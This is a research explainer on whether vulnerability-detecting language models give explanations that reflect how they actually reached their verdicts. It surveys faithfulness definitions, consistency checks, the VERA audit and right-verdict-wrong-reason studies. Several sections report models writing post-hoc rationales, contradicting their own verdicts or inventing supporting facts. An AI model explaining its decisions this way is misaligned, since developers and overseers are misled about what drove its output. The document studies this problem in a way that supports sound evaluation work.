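# Do fine-tuned models' vulnerability explanations reflect how they reached their verdicts?

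## What would make a vulnerability explanation faithful to the verdict?

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data or take over the machine. Security teams have long looked for vulnerabilities with static analysers, which match source code against rules. More recently, researchers have given large language models a function and asked whether it is vulnerable and why. The *verdict* is the model's decision that the code is vulnerable or safe, and the *explanation* is the text it gives as the reason. Nothing in the way these models work guarantees that the explanation accounts for the verdict, though a developer who reads both will assume that it does.

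### What the detectors output, and how they learn to

Some detectors put a classifier on top of a language model and return only yes or no, without a reason. *R2Vul* (Weyssow, Li and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix this with a detector that writes its reasoning before its verdict. For a vulnerable function, the reasoning covers the offending lines, how they create the flaw, what an attacker could gain, and the matching entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar order, with a field for the reason followed by a field for the result. An explanation that the model writes step by step before the verdict is called a *reasoning trace*.

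Both groups start from open models and adapt them to the job by *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) or a close relative of it. In SFT the trainer pairs each input with a desired output and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it tends to reproduce those outputs. Adjusting every weight is expensive, so Huang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) on their five models of roughly seven to eight billion parameters. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀, of size d × k, and adds a correction:

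W = W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is far smaller than d or k.

Only B and A change during training. With r = 8, the value used in that study, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

Datasets of vulnerable code mostly contain code and labels, so a stronger model, the *teacher*, writes the explanations, and a smaller model, the *student*, trains on them. In both projects the teacher was given the correct verdict before writing, which makes its text a *label-conditioned rationale*. Huang and colleagues gave their teacher the true label, the CWE entry, the project name and the developer's commit message. Weyssow and colleagues did much the same, but also swapped the label and had the teacher argue for the wrong verdict, so that the student could learn from the contrast. This shows that a capable teacher can write a fluent argument for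 either verdict on the same function. SFT then trains the student to reproduce the approved text word by word, regardless of how that text relates to the student's own verdict.

A *patch pair* is a vulnerable function together with the version in which developers fixed it. From a pool of 24,758 vulnerable functions and 19,418 fixed ones, Huang and colleagues collected pairs by matching function names within a single commit (one recorded change to a project). The two versions can differ by a single condition, so a detector that responds to the general look of the code will tend to give both the same verdict.

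### One function, four explanations

Take this C function:

```c
void store_name(const char *src, size_t len)
{
    char tag[8];
    char buf[64];

    strcpy(tag, "user");
    memcpy(buf, src, len);
    save_record(tag, buf, len);
}
```

The `memcpy` call copies `len` bytes into `buf`, which has room for 64, and no line checks `len`. If a caller passes 200, the function writes 136 bytes past the end of the buffer, which is an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). The `strcpy` call is safe because it always copies five bytes (four letters and a terminating zero) into a space of eight. `strcpy` has a bad reputation because it ignores the size of the destination. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) used safe `strcpy` calls like this one as decoys when testing general models that they prompted and did not fine-tune. To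 repair the function, a developer would put `if (len > sizeof buf) return;` before the `memcpy` call, and the two versions would form a patch pair.

Suppose a detector correctly returns "vulnerable". A *correct explanation* names the actual flaw in the code, here the unchecked `memcpy`, regardless of what decided the verdict. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what decided the verdict, which nobody can tell by reading the code. For simplicity, suppose that exactly one of the two calls decided the verdict.

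| Explanation names | Verdict came from | Correct? | Faithful? | Verdict after adding the length check | Verdict after removing `strcpy` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `memcpy` | `memcpy` | yes | yes | safe | vulnerable |
| `memcpy` | `strcpy` | yes | no | vulnerable | safe |
| `strcpy` | `strcpy` | no | yes | vulnerable | safe |
| `strcpy` | `memcpy` | no | no | safe | vulnerable |

The developer sees only the left-hand column. An explanation that names `memcpy` would get full marks from any security expert, even if the model was responding to `strcpy` and would wave through the same overflow in a function without one. Conversely, a model that blames `strcpy` because `strcpy` really did tip the verdict has produced bad security analysis and a true account of itself. (Whoever maintains the detector would be glad of it. It identifies the bad habit.)

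The two right-hand columns suggest how to tell these cases apart experimentally. A *cited-flaw edit* removes only the flaw that the explanation names. A *control edit* is of similar size but leaves that flaw in place. A *semantic-preserving edit*, such as renaming `buf`, doesn't change the program's behaviour, so it shouldn't change the verdict. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict changes after an edit. Real models may not fit the table so neatly, because a verdict can depend on both calls together or on neither. The same model can also return different answers to the same input on different runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns, so a single flip is weak evidence that the edit caused the change.

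### Accuracy about the model, not about the code

Under the usual definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an interpretation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. An interpretation can easily have one without the other. One of their examples is a component that learns from textual explanations to generate an explanation of a model's decision. They point out that this training aims at plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Training a student model to imitate a teacher's rationales is very similar.

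Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people cannot see the model's reasoning. Nor should the tests rely on human-supplied right answers, because an explanation of a mistaken prediction can be just as faithful as one of a correct prediction. An expert who approves the words "unchecked `memcpy`" has checked the C code, but not how the detector reached its verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

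How could anyone measure it, then? Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Someone who reads "vulnerable, because nothing checks `len`" should expect "safe" once a check is there. Their score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

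gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an observer predicts 70% of a model's answers without its explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 30%, because the explanations removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error. Across 18 general models, none of them fine-tuned for vulnerability detection, the gains ranged from 11% to 37% on questions about health, business and ethics. The observers were other language models, and between 5% and 15% of explanations led all of them to the wrong prediction. Self-explanations can therefore carry information about a decision, but these results don't show whether that holds for a seven-billion-parameter student model trained on explanations of C code that it didn't write.

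The explanation also has to leave out what did not matter. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) states that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if it influenced the decision. Without the "only if", a model could meet the requirement by repeating its whole input, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, observe of one earlier test. Similarly, a vulnerability report that lists every library call in the function doesn't show which calls influenced the verdict.

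### Describing the decision, or helping to cause it

So far, "faithful" has meant that the explanation accurately describes what decided the verdict. Siegel and colleagues distinguish this *explanatory faithfulness* from *causal faithfulness*, where the explanation's text itself helped produce the verdict, so changing the text can change the verdict.

It matters whether a model writes its verdict or its explanation first, because a language model produces its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes each token from everything before it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, write the two orders as y ⊕ ε and ε ⊕ y, where y is the answer, ε is the explanation and ⊕ means "followed by". In y ⊕ ε, the verdict comes first, so the explanation cannot have caused the verdict, though it may still accurately describe how the model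 reached that verdict.

In the order ε ⊕ y, the trace can influence the verdict, but the model doesn't have to use it because it can still reach the verdict directly from the code in the input. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, a few lines later without noting the correction. Following the written steps would have led to a different answer.

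A trace can be causally faithful and still mislead. For example, a detector might see `strcpy`, open its trace with "this function is unsafe", then blame `memcpy` and base its verdict on that trace. Rewriting the trace would change the verdict, so the trace does affect it, but the trace never mentions the `strcpy` that prompted its opening words. Whether a trace affects the verdict and whether it names the verdict's original cause therefore need separate experiments. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes the two by the computation being tested: editing the reasoning before an answer tests how the model decides, while testing an explanation for a fixed answer tests how the model explains. The paper also raises the possibility that a model could pass every behavioural test even though its explanation never drew on the actual cause. A student model that had learned to blame every `memcpy`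 would often name the real cause of its verdict, but only by luck.

Mayne and colleagues do not think causal faithfulness is the property to insist on. They accept that explanations tend to be more faithful when the answer depends on them, but they expect stronger models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so fewer explanations will have a causal role. Both causal and explanatory faithfulness are worth testing when a detector writes its trace before its verdict, but only explanatory faithfulness is possible when it writes the explanation afterwards.

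Barez and colleagues combine both ideas in a list of four conditions. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They say soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but then describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. The first position is better for vulnerability detection. If soundness were required, no unsound explanation could be faithful, so the detector that really is responding to `strcpy` could not give a faithful account of doing so.

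Consistency is a weaker standard than any of these. An *explanation-verdict inconsistency* occurs when the explanation argues for one verdict and the model gives the other, as in "nothing limits `len`, so the copy can overflow the buffer; the code is safe." This is good evidence that the verdict did not follow from the text, so *RFEval* (2026) makes consistency a condition of faithful reasoning, alongside a separate condition of causal influence. But agreement between the two is little evidence that the explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava edited a model's knowledge to produce two versions, one that treats Berlin as the capital of France and one that treats London as the capital. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. "No, because Berlin is" and "no, because London is" both fit that answer, but each is unfaithful when given by the version that holds the other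 belief.

### The same word for other things

The security literature also uses "faithful" in senses that have little to do with how a model reached its verdict. Ullah and colleagues, for example, define faithful reasoning as the right reasoning for the right answer. By that standard, a model that names `memcpy` while responding to `strcpy` is faithful and one that truthfully names `strcpy` is not, which reverses the table's classification. Their finding that prompted models sometimes give a right answer with a wrong reason is therefore about correctness, and does not directly show what decided the answers.

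In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), Johnson, Fomina and colleagues had four security trainers rate whether explanations were "faithful", meaning free of hallucination, with accuracy as a separate criterion. The trainers rated every explanation good or better for faithfulness. But GPT-4o, which was prompted and not fine-tuned, had no verdict of its own to be faithful to, because it only explained verdicts from a static analyser. The study also found that the explanations implied a real flaw even when the analyser had raised a false alarm. This use of "faithful" has precedent in older work on text generation, where an output was faithful if its input supported it, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). The term "causal concept faithfulness", which comes from outside security, can also mislead.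 *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses it for a comparison between the factors an explanation implies were influential and those that truly were, which is explanatory faithfulness.

### What goes wrong in practice

*TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of language-model components, including the fine-tuned R2Vul detector, that has found 203 confirmed vulnerabilities in open-source software. In the team's experience, a correct alert with a wrong explanation can do more damage than an incorrect alert, because the developer sees that the explanation is flawed and dismisses the entire warning. They write that training the detector on better-grounded reasoning made this happen less often, but they give no figures. In the example function, a developer might read "`strcpy` may overflow `tag`", count five bytes, see that they fit, and close the ticket without fixing the `memcpy`.

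A competent reader can catch an incorrect explanation, but one that is correct and still unfaithful to the verdict contains no error to find. A developer might add the missing length check it describes, run the detector again and still get "vulnerable", even though the code is now safe. Or a team might read a few dozen correct explanations about missing length checks, conclude that the detector bases its verdicts on them, and stop looking for them by hand.

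## How often does an explanation contradict its own verdict?

A reader can spot some unfaithful explanations without knowing anything about the model, because they contradict their own verdicts. Few published studies report how often this happens in models fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities. For general models that were prompted but not fine-tuned, reported rates range from 5% or less to around 70%, largely because the studies count different things.

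### Hiding the verdict from the judge

A detector might label a function "safe" and give the explanation "nothing limits `len`, so the copy can overflow `buf`; the code is safe." To test the explanation, an experimenter deletes its last four words and the field that holds the verdict, then shows the rest to a judge, which can be a person or another language model. The judge picks the verdict that the remaining text supports. Here that is "vulnerable", so the case counts as inconsistent. The judge needs a third option, "neither", for explanations that describe the code without supporting either verdict. The judge also shouldn't see the code, because it may then assess the function itself instead of the explanation.

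Researchers often take a shortcut and show the judge both the explanation and the verdict. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. The prompt tells the judge, Qwen3-32B, to ignore whether the answer is right and rate only whether it matches the reasoning. An empty reasoning field counts as consistent and a missing answer as inconsistent, so a model that often runs out of space before answering would appear to contradict itself. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) uses the same kind of judgement to calculate the share of test cases that are consistent. RFEval's "stance consistency" is a similar measure. This shortcut is weaker because a judge that has seen the verdict can read the explanation charitably.

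### The first counts

SecLLMHolmes, a framework built by Ullah and colleagues in 2023, compared verdicts and explanations separately with correct answers but did not compare them with each other. GPT-4 extracted the verdict from each response (yes, no or no clear answer) and summarized the stated reason in 100 words. The framework then used three measures to compare the summary with a reference explanation written by the research team: word overlap, embedding similarity and GPT-4's judgment. An explanation passed if at least two measures indicated a match. GPT-4's judgment was correct for 48 of the 50 summaries that the team checked by hand.

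Ullah and colleagues found that the answer and the reasoning agreed in the vast majority of cases, but every model sometimes gave a wrong answer after correct reasoning. For example, Google's chat-bison was given a C program that passes user input to a system command. Its explanation was that command injection was possible because the program filters out semicolons but not `|`, `$` or `&&`, yet its verdict was that the code was safe from command injection. None of the eight models was fine-tuned for the task.

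On a yes-or-no question, a correct explanation supports the correct verdict, so a wrong verdict after it is a contradiction. A correct verdict after a wrong explanation isn't necessarily one. *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (2023) counts this case as self-contradictory too, but "`strcpy` may overflow `tag`, so the function is vulnerable" can be wrong about `strcpy` and still support a correct verdict. Likewise, the 30.3% of correct verdicts that had incorrect reasoning in *Beyond True or False* (2026) are not necessarily contradictions, since the paper lists contradiction as only one of twelve ways for vulnerability reasoning to fail.

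In *To Err is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), three of the researchers independently rated 300 responses from 14 prompted models and marked 14 responses, just under 5%, as logically inconsistent. But all 300 responses had the verdict "vulnerable", so the sample could not include a case like chat-bison's, where the model describes a flaw and then calls the code safe.

### A record that a program can check

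*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir et al., 2026) replaces free-prose explanations with a form. Its system, VERA (Vulnerability Explanation Reasoning Auditor), treats a memory bug as a sequence of states. A piece of memory starts as NULL, becomes ALLOC when the program allocates it, and becomes FREED when the program releases it. Reading FREED memory is a use-after-free (CWE-416), releasing it again is a double free (CWE-415), and losing the last pointer to ALLOC memory is a memory leak (CWE-401).

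Their running example is a function that evicts an entry `e` from a cache. It frees the entry once nobody is using it, then passes the entry's name to a logging call, which is a use-after-free. Earlier, the function calls `cache_remove`, which only deletes a key from an index, but an outdated comment suggests that it removes the entry itself. A model that believed the comment filled in the four blocks like this:

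| Block | Contents | Entry in the cache example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | variables, starting states, memory operations, aliases (other names for the same memory) | `e` starts as ALLOC; the list omits both real `free` calls |
| 2. Trace | each state change, in order, on each path through the code | `cache_remove` turns `e` to FREED, then the code reads `e->refs` |
| 3. Property audit | a ruling on each weakness type | use-after-free identified |
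| 4. Conclusion | the verdict and the rule broken | vulnerable, CWE-416 |

The verdict and weakness type are right, but the explanation is false. The same comment also misled a language model that judged the free-prose version. When the explanation is in the form, a program can search the given code for `free` and find that `cache_remove` has none.

VERA checks each record for eight types of failure. In the table, "rule" means a deterministic program and "model" means a call to a language model.

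| Failure type | What went wrong | Checked by | Injected errors caught | Records that failed, by detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope error | variable or operation missing or invented, or wrong starting state | rule | 53–68% | 47–59% |
| External assumption | unsupported claim about other code or project habits | model | 20–100% | left out |
| State transition error | wrong operation, variable or order | rule | 100% | 23–47% |
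| Alias error | two names for one piece of memory not kept in step | model | 17–100% | left out |
| Trace incompleteness | skipped step on a variable that the trace follows | rule | 59–71% | 11–33% |
| Path fabrication | path through the code that doesn't exist | rule | 100% | 13–34% |
| Dead code reliance | evidence from lines that can never run | rule | 44–91% | 0% |
| Verdict inconsistency | conclusion at odds with the analysis | rule and model | 100% | 50–69% |

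A record with any definite failure gets the rating "major errors", even if its verdict is correct. A record with only warnings, such as a call to a function whose code is missing from the input, gets "minor errors". The other two ratings are "no error" and "incomplete record".

### Testing the judge with planted errors

The "injected errors caught" column comes from a mutation test, a technique from software testing in which the tester plants known faults and counts how many the checker finds. Hu and colleagues took records written by Anthropic's Sonnet-5, preferring ones without errors, and altered them in 13 ways. They deleted steps, invented variables, reversed the order of operations and flipped verdicts. The ranges cover five weakness types and, for the two checks that rely wholly on a language model, three different judge models. (For skipped steps, the paper's text gives an overall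 figure of 91.5%, which doesn't fit its own results of 59% to 71% by weakness type.)

VERA caught every planted verdict inconsistency and raised false alarms on at most 2% of records with a different fault. A language model that worked through the same eight checks on the same records caught 75% to 100%. With Mistral's model as the judge, it also raised false alarms on 14% to 19%. False alarms matter a great deal when real contradictions are rare. If p is the true rate, r the share of contradictions that the judge catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

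measured rate = p × r + (1 − p) × f.

With p = 5%, r = 100% and f = 19%, the measured rate is 23%.

The verdict check has three parts. It tests whether the trace contains the state changes that each claimed weakness requires, whether the written rationale fits the trace, and whether the verdict in block 4 follows from the rulings in block 3. Flipping a verdict mainly tests the third part, so the perfect score is weak evidence about the other two. The scoring also excluded errors that were already in the records, so the test doesn't measure how many of VERA's alarms on unaltered records are correct.

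### What VERA found

Hu and colleagues ran six prompted models, none of them fine-tuned for vulnerability detection, on 851 patch pairs in C and C++. Five produced a usable record at least 97% of the time, and the sixth, Nemotron, did so about 75% of the time. The share of records that then failed the verdict check was 50% for Gemma, 51% for Nemotron, 54% for Llama, 66% for Sonnet-5, 67% for Qwen and 69% for GLM. Records with a correct verdict failed more often (64%) than those with an incorrect one (59%).

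The 50–69% range is better treated as an upper limit on how often an explanation contradicts its verdict, because it combines all three parts of the check. In one record, Sonnet-5's trace set a pointer to NULL and used it in the next step, yet the model ruled that the code had no null-pointer problem. VERA counts that as a verdict inconsistency, although the conflict is between the trace and a ruling and doesn't involve the verdict.

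Another result in the same paper shows how much the measured inconsistency rate depends on the judge. Three language models each listed the errors in the same 3,000 records, without preset categories. One judge gave 143 labels meaning that the verdict contradicts the audit, another gave 422 and the third gave 2,152. If no judge gave a record more than one such label, the inconsistency rates were 5%, 14% and 72%.

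Language-model judges found a verdict inconsistency in 0% to 5% of ordinary free-form explanations, while VERA found one in 65% of the structured records. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to judges inferring coherence from parts that each sound right. More broadly, they report that a judge given the whole explanation missed 87% of the errors that VERA found. But VERA was checking forms rather than prose, and a model may well contradict itself more when it has to fill in dozens of linked fields. For free prose from prompted models, the hand count of about 5% looks like the better guide, though it comes from older models and covers only "vulnerable" verdicts.

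Apart from contradicting their verdicts, the detectors often made errors about the code. About half of all records omitted or invented a variable or memory operation, and around two in five contained a wrong state change. Missing context added to the errors. A model can establish that a program never releases a resource (CWE-772) only by following every path out of the function, including into code it hasn't seen. For this weakness, the models flagged 75% of real cases and 73% of safe functions, sometimes citing release operations that weren't in the source.

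All six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, and VERA found a reasoning error in 98% of those cases, most often at the verdict check. That check also failed for both the unpatched and patched versions in 57% of 777 patch pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models flag code based on its overall appearance and then generate a trace to fit. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but a model that is bad at filling in the form would also fail on both versions.

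### What the 60% in the abstract counts

In a separate audit, two security experts read free-form explanations from four prompted models on 64 patch pairs, all for use-after-free bugs. According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct vulnerability verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. This figure does not measure how often explanations contradicted their verdicts.

The closest figure to a contradiction rate in the audit's results table is the error rate for Sonnet-5's claims about outside knowledge, such as citations of published vulnerabilities. Sonnet-5 made such claims in 44% of its responses, and 61% of the claims were wrong. GPT-5.5 made them in 2% of its responses, and GPT-5.6 and Gemma made none, so the experts had too few to calculate error rates for those three models. The table separately lists vague claims about code or conventions that the models couldn't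 see, which appeared in 19% to 34% of responses.

The headline figure of 60% may be fair for Sonnet-5, but it doesn't describe all four models. For Sonnet-5, 61% of 44% is about 27%, and adding its 34% of vague responses makes 61%, provided that no response had both faults. The same sum gives at most 21% for GPT-5.5, 28% for GPT-5.6 and 22% for Gemma. The table also covers all responses, not just those with correct verdicts.

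### Fine-tuned detectors

None of these counts comes from a model fine-tuned for vulnerability detection, though such a count wouldn't be hard to produce. A judge could read the "reason" field from the detectors that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned, with the "result" field hidden. Their study scores the results against the true labels and compares the detectors' reasoning with the teacher's only where the verdict was wrong, so it leaves out any contradiction that accompanied a correct verdict.

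Measuring how often explanations contradict their verdicts would help show why fine-tuning with explanations made some detectors miss more vulnerabilities. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek-LLM-7B caught fell from 73% to 46%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model defaults to "safe" when it can't build a complete argument for a flaw. If so, the explanations for missed vulnerabilities should describe no flaw, and explanations that describe one but end in "safe" would count against the idea.

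Supervised fine-tuning on explanations written to fit known labels probably keeps contradictions rare, since the student model sees thousands of matching pairs. But it could learn to produce matching pairs without using the explanation to reach the verdict. Reinforcement learning may make contradictions more common. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning*, models that handle images and text contradicted their reasoning more often after training with GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. This has prompted work on rewards for consistency, but these models weren't looking for vulnerabilities.

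### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a detector's trace concludes that the `memcpy` call overflows, but the detector then returns "safe". The trace's reasoning would have led to "vulnerable", so something else decided the verdict, perhaps a feature of the code, a general tendency to answer "safe", or chance in sampling the last few tokens. The trace may still have made "safe" less likely. When the explanation comes after the verdict, a contradiction shows instead that the explanation doesn't account for the verdict.

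An inconsistency rate is therefore the minimum share of cases in which the explanation did not determine the verdict, leaving aside the judge's mistakes. If the rate is 5%, we don't know whether the explanation determined the verdict in the other 95%. Some agreement would also occur by chance. If a detector returned "vulnerable" for 80% of functions and its explanations independently argued for "vulnerable" 80% of the time, the two would agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases.

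A likelier cause of agreement is an early guess that shapes both the explanation and the verdict. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such guesses in five small general models, which they prompted with yes-or-no questions on subjects such as sport and social behaviour. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it began to reason. They then took the average for questions that it went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for "no":

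w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

The more closely a new question's activations aligned with w, the more likely the final answer was "yes". On three of the four tasks, a score based on this alignment usually ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90% of the time. On the fourth, logical deduction, it did so only 69% to 88% of the time. Written reasoning improved accuracy most on that task, so the models were probably working out more of the answer as they wrote.

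Cox and colleagues then added multiples of w to the activations while the model was writing, to push it towards the wrong answer. This flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. Sometimes a model stated true facts and drew a wrong conclusion that didn't follow from them, which a consistency check would catch. At other times it invented a fact that supported the wrong answer, as when one model called Lionel Messi a basketball player and then misjudged a sentence about him. A consistency check would pass that explanation because it agrees with the answer.

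The experiment is an imperfect model of early guesses because the push continued throughout the response, so it could affect the final answer directly as well as through the text. Even when a model guesses early, the text can still affect the answer. On a task about spotting anachronisms, the answer was almost perfectly predictable beforehand, yet substituting a misleading trace changed more than half of the answers in every model.

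If a vulnerability detector makes an early guess of "vulnerable", its explanation might not need to include anything false to support that guess. Most C functions longer than a few lines contain a copy, a pointer or an unchecked value that the explanation could accurately cite. The explanation would then agree with the verdict whether or not that code influenced the verdict.

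## How often is the right label given for a wrong reason?

An explanation can accompany a correct verdict but name the wrong flaw, as when a detector labels `store_name` vulnerable but cites the harmless `strcpy` as the reason. In studies that prompted general models without fine-tuning them, roughly 35% to 60% of correct verdicts came with a wrong reason, depending on the model and the counting method. For models fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities, published scores give only upper limits on this share, from 14% to 53% of correct "vulnerable" verdicts.

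### Checking the reason as well as the verdict

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave ten general models 114 known vulnerabilities, each with its patched version. They fine-tuned none of the ten, which ranged from a three-billion-parameter Llama to Gemini-2.5-Pro and Grok-4. Each function came with surrounding code, such as its callers and the types it uses. In a basic prompt, the researchers asked for a verdict and a reason. In a second prompt, they also named a CWE type and asked whether the code had a flaw of that type.

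GPT-5 wrote a reference explanation for each flaw, using the public vulnerability report, the developers' discussions and the code change. It rated its confidence in each explanation from 1 to 5, and two of the researchers reviewed those rated below 4. GPT-5 also judged whether each model's reason matched the reference. The researchers then checked 200 reasons it had rejected, 20 per model, and overturned six, an error rate of 3%. The sample included only rejected reasons, so it can't show how often GPT-5 accepted a wrong one.

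The judge's decisions feed into an adjusted score:

| Code | Verdict | Reason | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| vulnerable | vulnerable | names the real flaw | true positive |
| vulnerable | vulnerable | names something else | false negative |
| vulnerable | safe | not checked | false negative |
| patched | safe | not checked | true negative |
| patched | vulnerable | still reports the fixed flaw | false positive |
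| patched | vulnerable | reports something else, or recognises the fix | true negative |

The last row is generous but defensible, because a patched function may well have other flaws that nobody has recorded.

Lu and colleagues summarise the results with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are right) and recall R (the share of vulnerable functions caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

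Grok-4, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 scored over 60% F1 when only the verdict had to be right, but under 50% when the reason had to be right too. Llama-3.1-8B's F1 dropped below 10% when the reason also counted. Reasoning correctly about both halves of a patch pair was harder still, and even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 managed it for fewer than 30% of pairs. Naming the CWE type helped.

### What the 36.4% counts

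Across the ten models, Lu and colleagues found that 36.4% of correct verdicts came with a wrong reason. They describe this as a share of all correct verdicts, which seems to include correct "safe" verdicts on patched code as well as correct "vulnerable" ones.

A "safe" verdict has no flaw to name, so the judge may not have checked the reasons for those verdicts, as in the scoring table. If so, all the wrong reasons belong to correct "vulnerable" verdicts, and the rate among these is 36.4% divided by their share of all correct verdicts. The rate would be 49% if a quarter of the correct verdicts were "safe", and 73% if half were. The paper doesn't report how many were "safe".

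### How often guessing works

Suppose a detector tosses a coin for each function in 100 patch pairs. Whenever the coin says "vulnerable", the detector adds the same stock sentence, "a copy operation has no length check". Suppose also that this happens to be the real flaw in 20 of the 100 vulnerable functions. On average, the results are:

| Functions | Correct verdicts | With a correct reason | With a wrong reason |
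|---|---|---|---|
| 100 vulnerable | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 patched | 50 | no flaw to name | no flaw to name |

The detector decides each verdict by coin flip, without reading any code, and gets half of them right. It gives wrong reasons for 40% of its correct verdicts, and for 80% of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts. The ten correct reasons are also luck, because those verdicts came from coin flips too.

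A detector that calls everything vulnerable scores even higher. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 67%. Scores "over 60%" for the best prompted models are therefore less impressive than they sound. A reason is much harder to guess than a verdict because there are many possible flaws but only two verdicts. That is why the scores fell so far once the judge checked the reasons.

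Real datasets also contain cues that predict the label better than a coin flip. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) trained a simple classifier using only the word counts in each function, without the order of the words. They compared it with the best published detectors on three popular datasets. The last column below adds the score for calling every function vulnerable, calculated from each dataset's share of vulnerable functions.

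| Dataset | Best published F1 | Word counts only | Always "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 96% | 86% | 9% |
| Devign | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| DiverseVul | 48% | 11% | 10% |

On BigVul, a classifier reached 86% using only word counts, from which nobody can follow a pointer or check a bound. On Devign, its F1 score is weak evidence of a shortcut because calling every function vulnerable scores slightly higher. Its accuracy there is more convincing, at 63% when 52% of functions are labelled "safe". On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that published detectors use such cues, only that the cues can raise scores on some datasets.

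### Splitting the correct verdicts

In *QuiLL*, Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2026) separated correct verdicts given for a right reason from those given for a wrong one. They prompted five general models, without fine-tuning them, on 15 vulnerabilities and their patches from Ullah and colleagues' set. Each model answered with and without a database that supplied similar vulnerabilities and their fixes.

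With that help, Gemini-1.5-Flash gave a correct verdict with a correct reason 19.2% of the time and a correct verdict with a wrong reason 31.3% of the time, so 62% of its correct verdicts had a wrong reason. Calculated from the published shares, the figure is 57% for Phi-4 and 43% for LLaMA-3-8B. GPT-4 got both verdict and reason right more often than any other model, 32.8% of the time, but only 22% of the time without the examples.

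These percentages depend on a crude test of what counts as a correct reason. Safdar and colleagues converted each reason and its reference into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how similar the two lists were. A score of at least 0.55 counted as correct. In one example, code from the multimedia project GPAC uses two numbers from a video stream as array positions without checking them. Gemini identified this flaw and scored 0.73. Llama classified the code as vulnerable but attributed this to generic overflows and uninitialised variables, and scored 0.35. GPT-4 classified the code as secure, on the grounds that it checked its input well enough, and scored 0.37. GPT-4's reason contradicted the reference but still scored slightly higher than Llama's, presumably because it was about the same subject as the reference. Reasons that score close to 0.55 could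 easily be misjudged.

QuiLL's combined score can also be high when the reason is wrong. It gives 0.6 for a correct verdict and adds 0.4 times the similarity. Llama gave a wrong reason for the GPAC flaw and still scored about 0.74, while Qwen2.5-Coder gave a correct one and scored 0.83.

### When the code looks different

A model that gets the reason right because it understands the flaw should still do so after harmless parts of the code are rewritten. Lu and colleagues tested this on 100 small C and C++ programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection with known flaws. They used 20 programs for each of five weakness types, including use-after-free and integer overflow. They marked the lines that create each flaw and left them alone, then made 26 kinds of edits to the rest that should not change the program's behaviour, such as renaming variables, splitting loops and inserting functions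 that do nothing useful. They compiled each result and had three language models vote on whether its behaviour had changed.

With the basic prompt, the ten models' average reasoning F1 halved, from 53.5% to 26.8%. The size of the fall varied a great deal:

| Model | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 58% |
| Grok-4 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69% | 23% |
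| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 12% |

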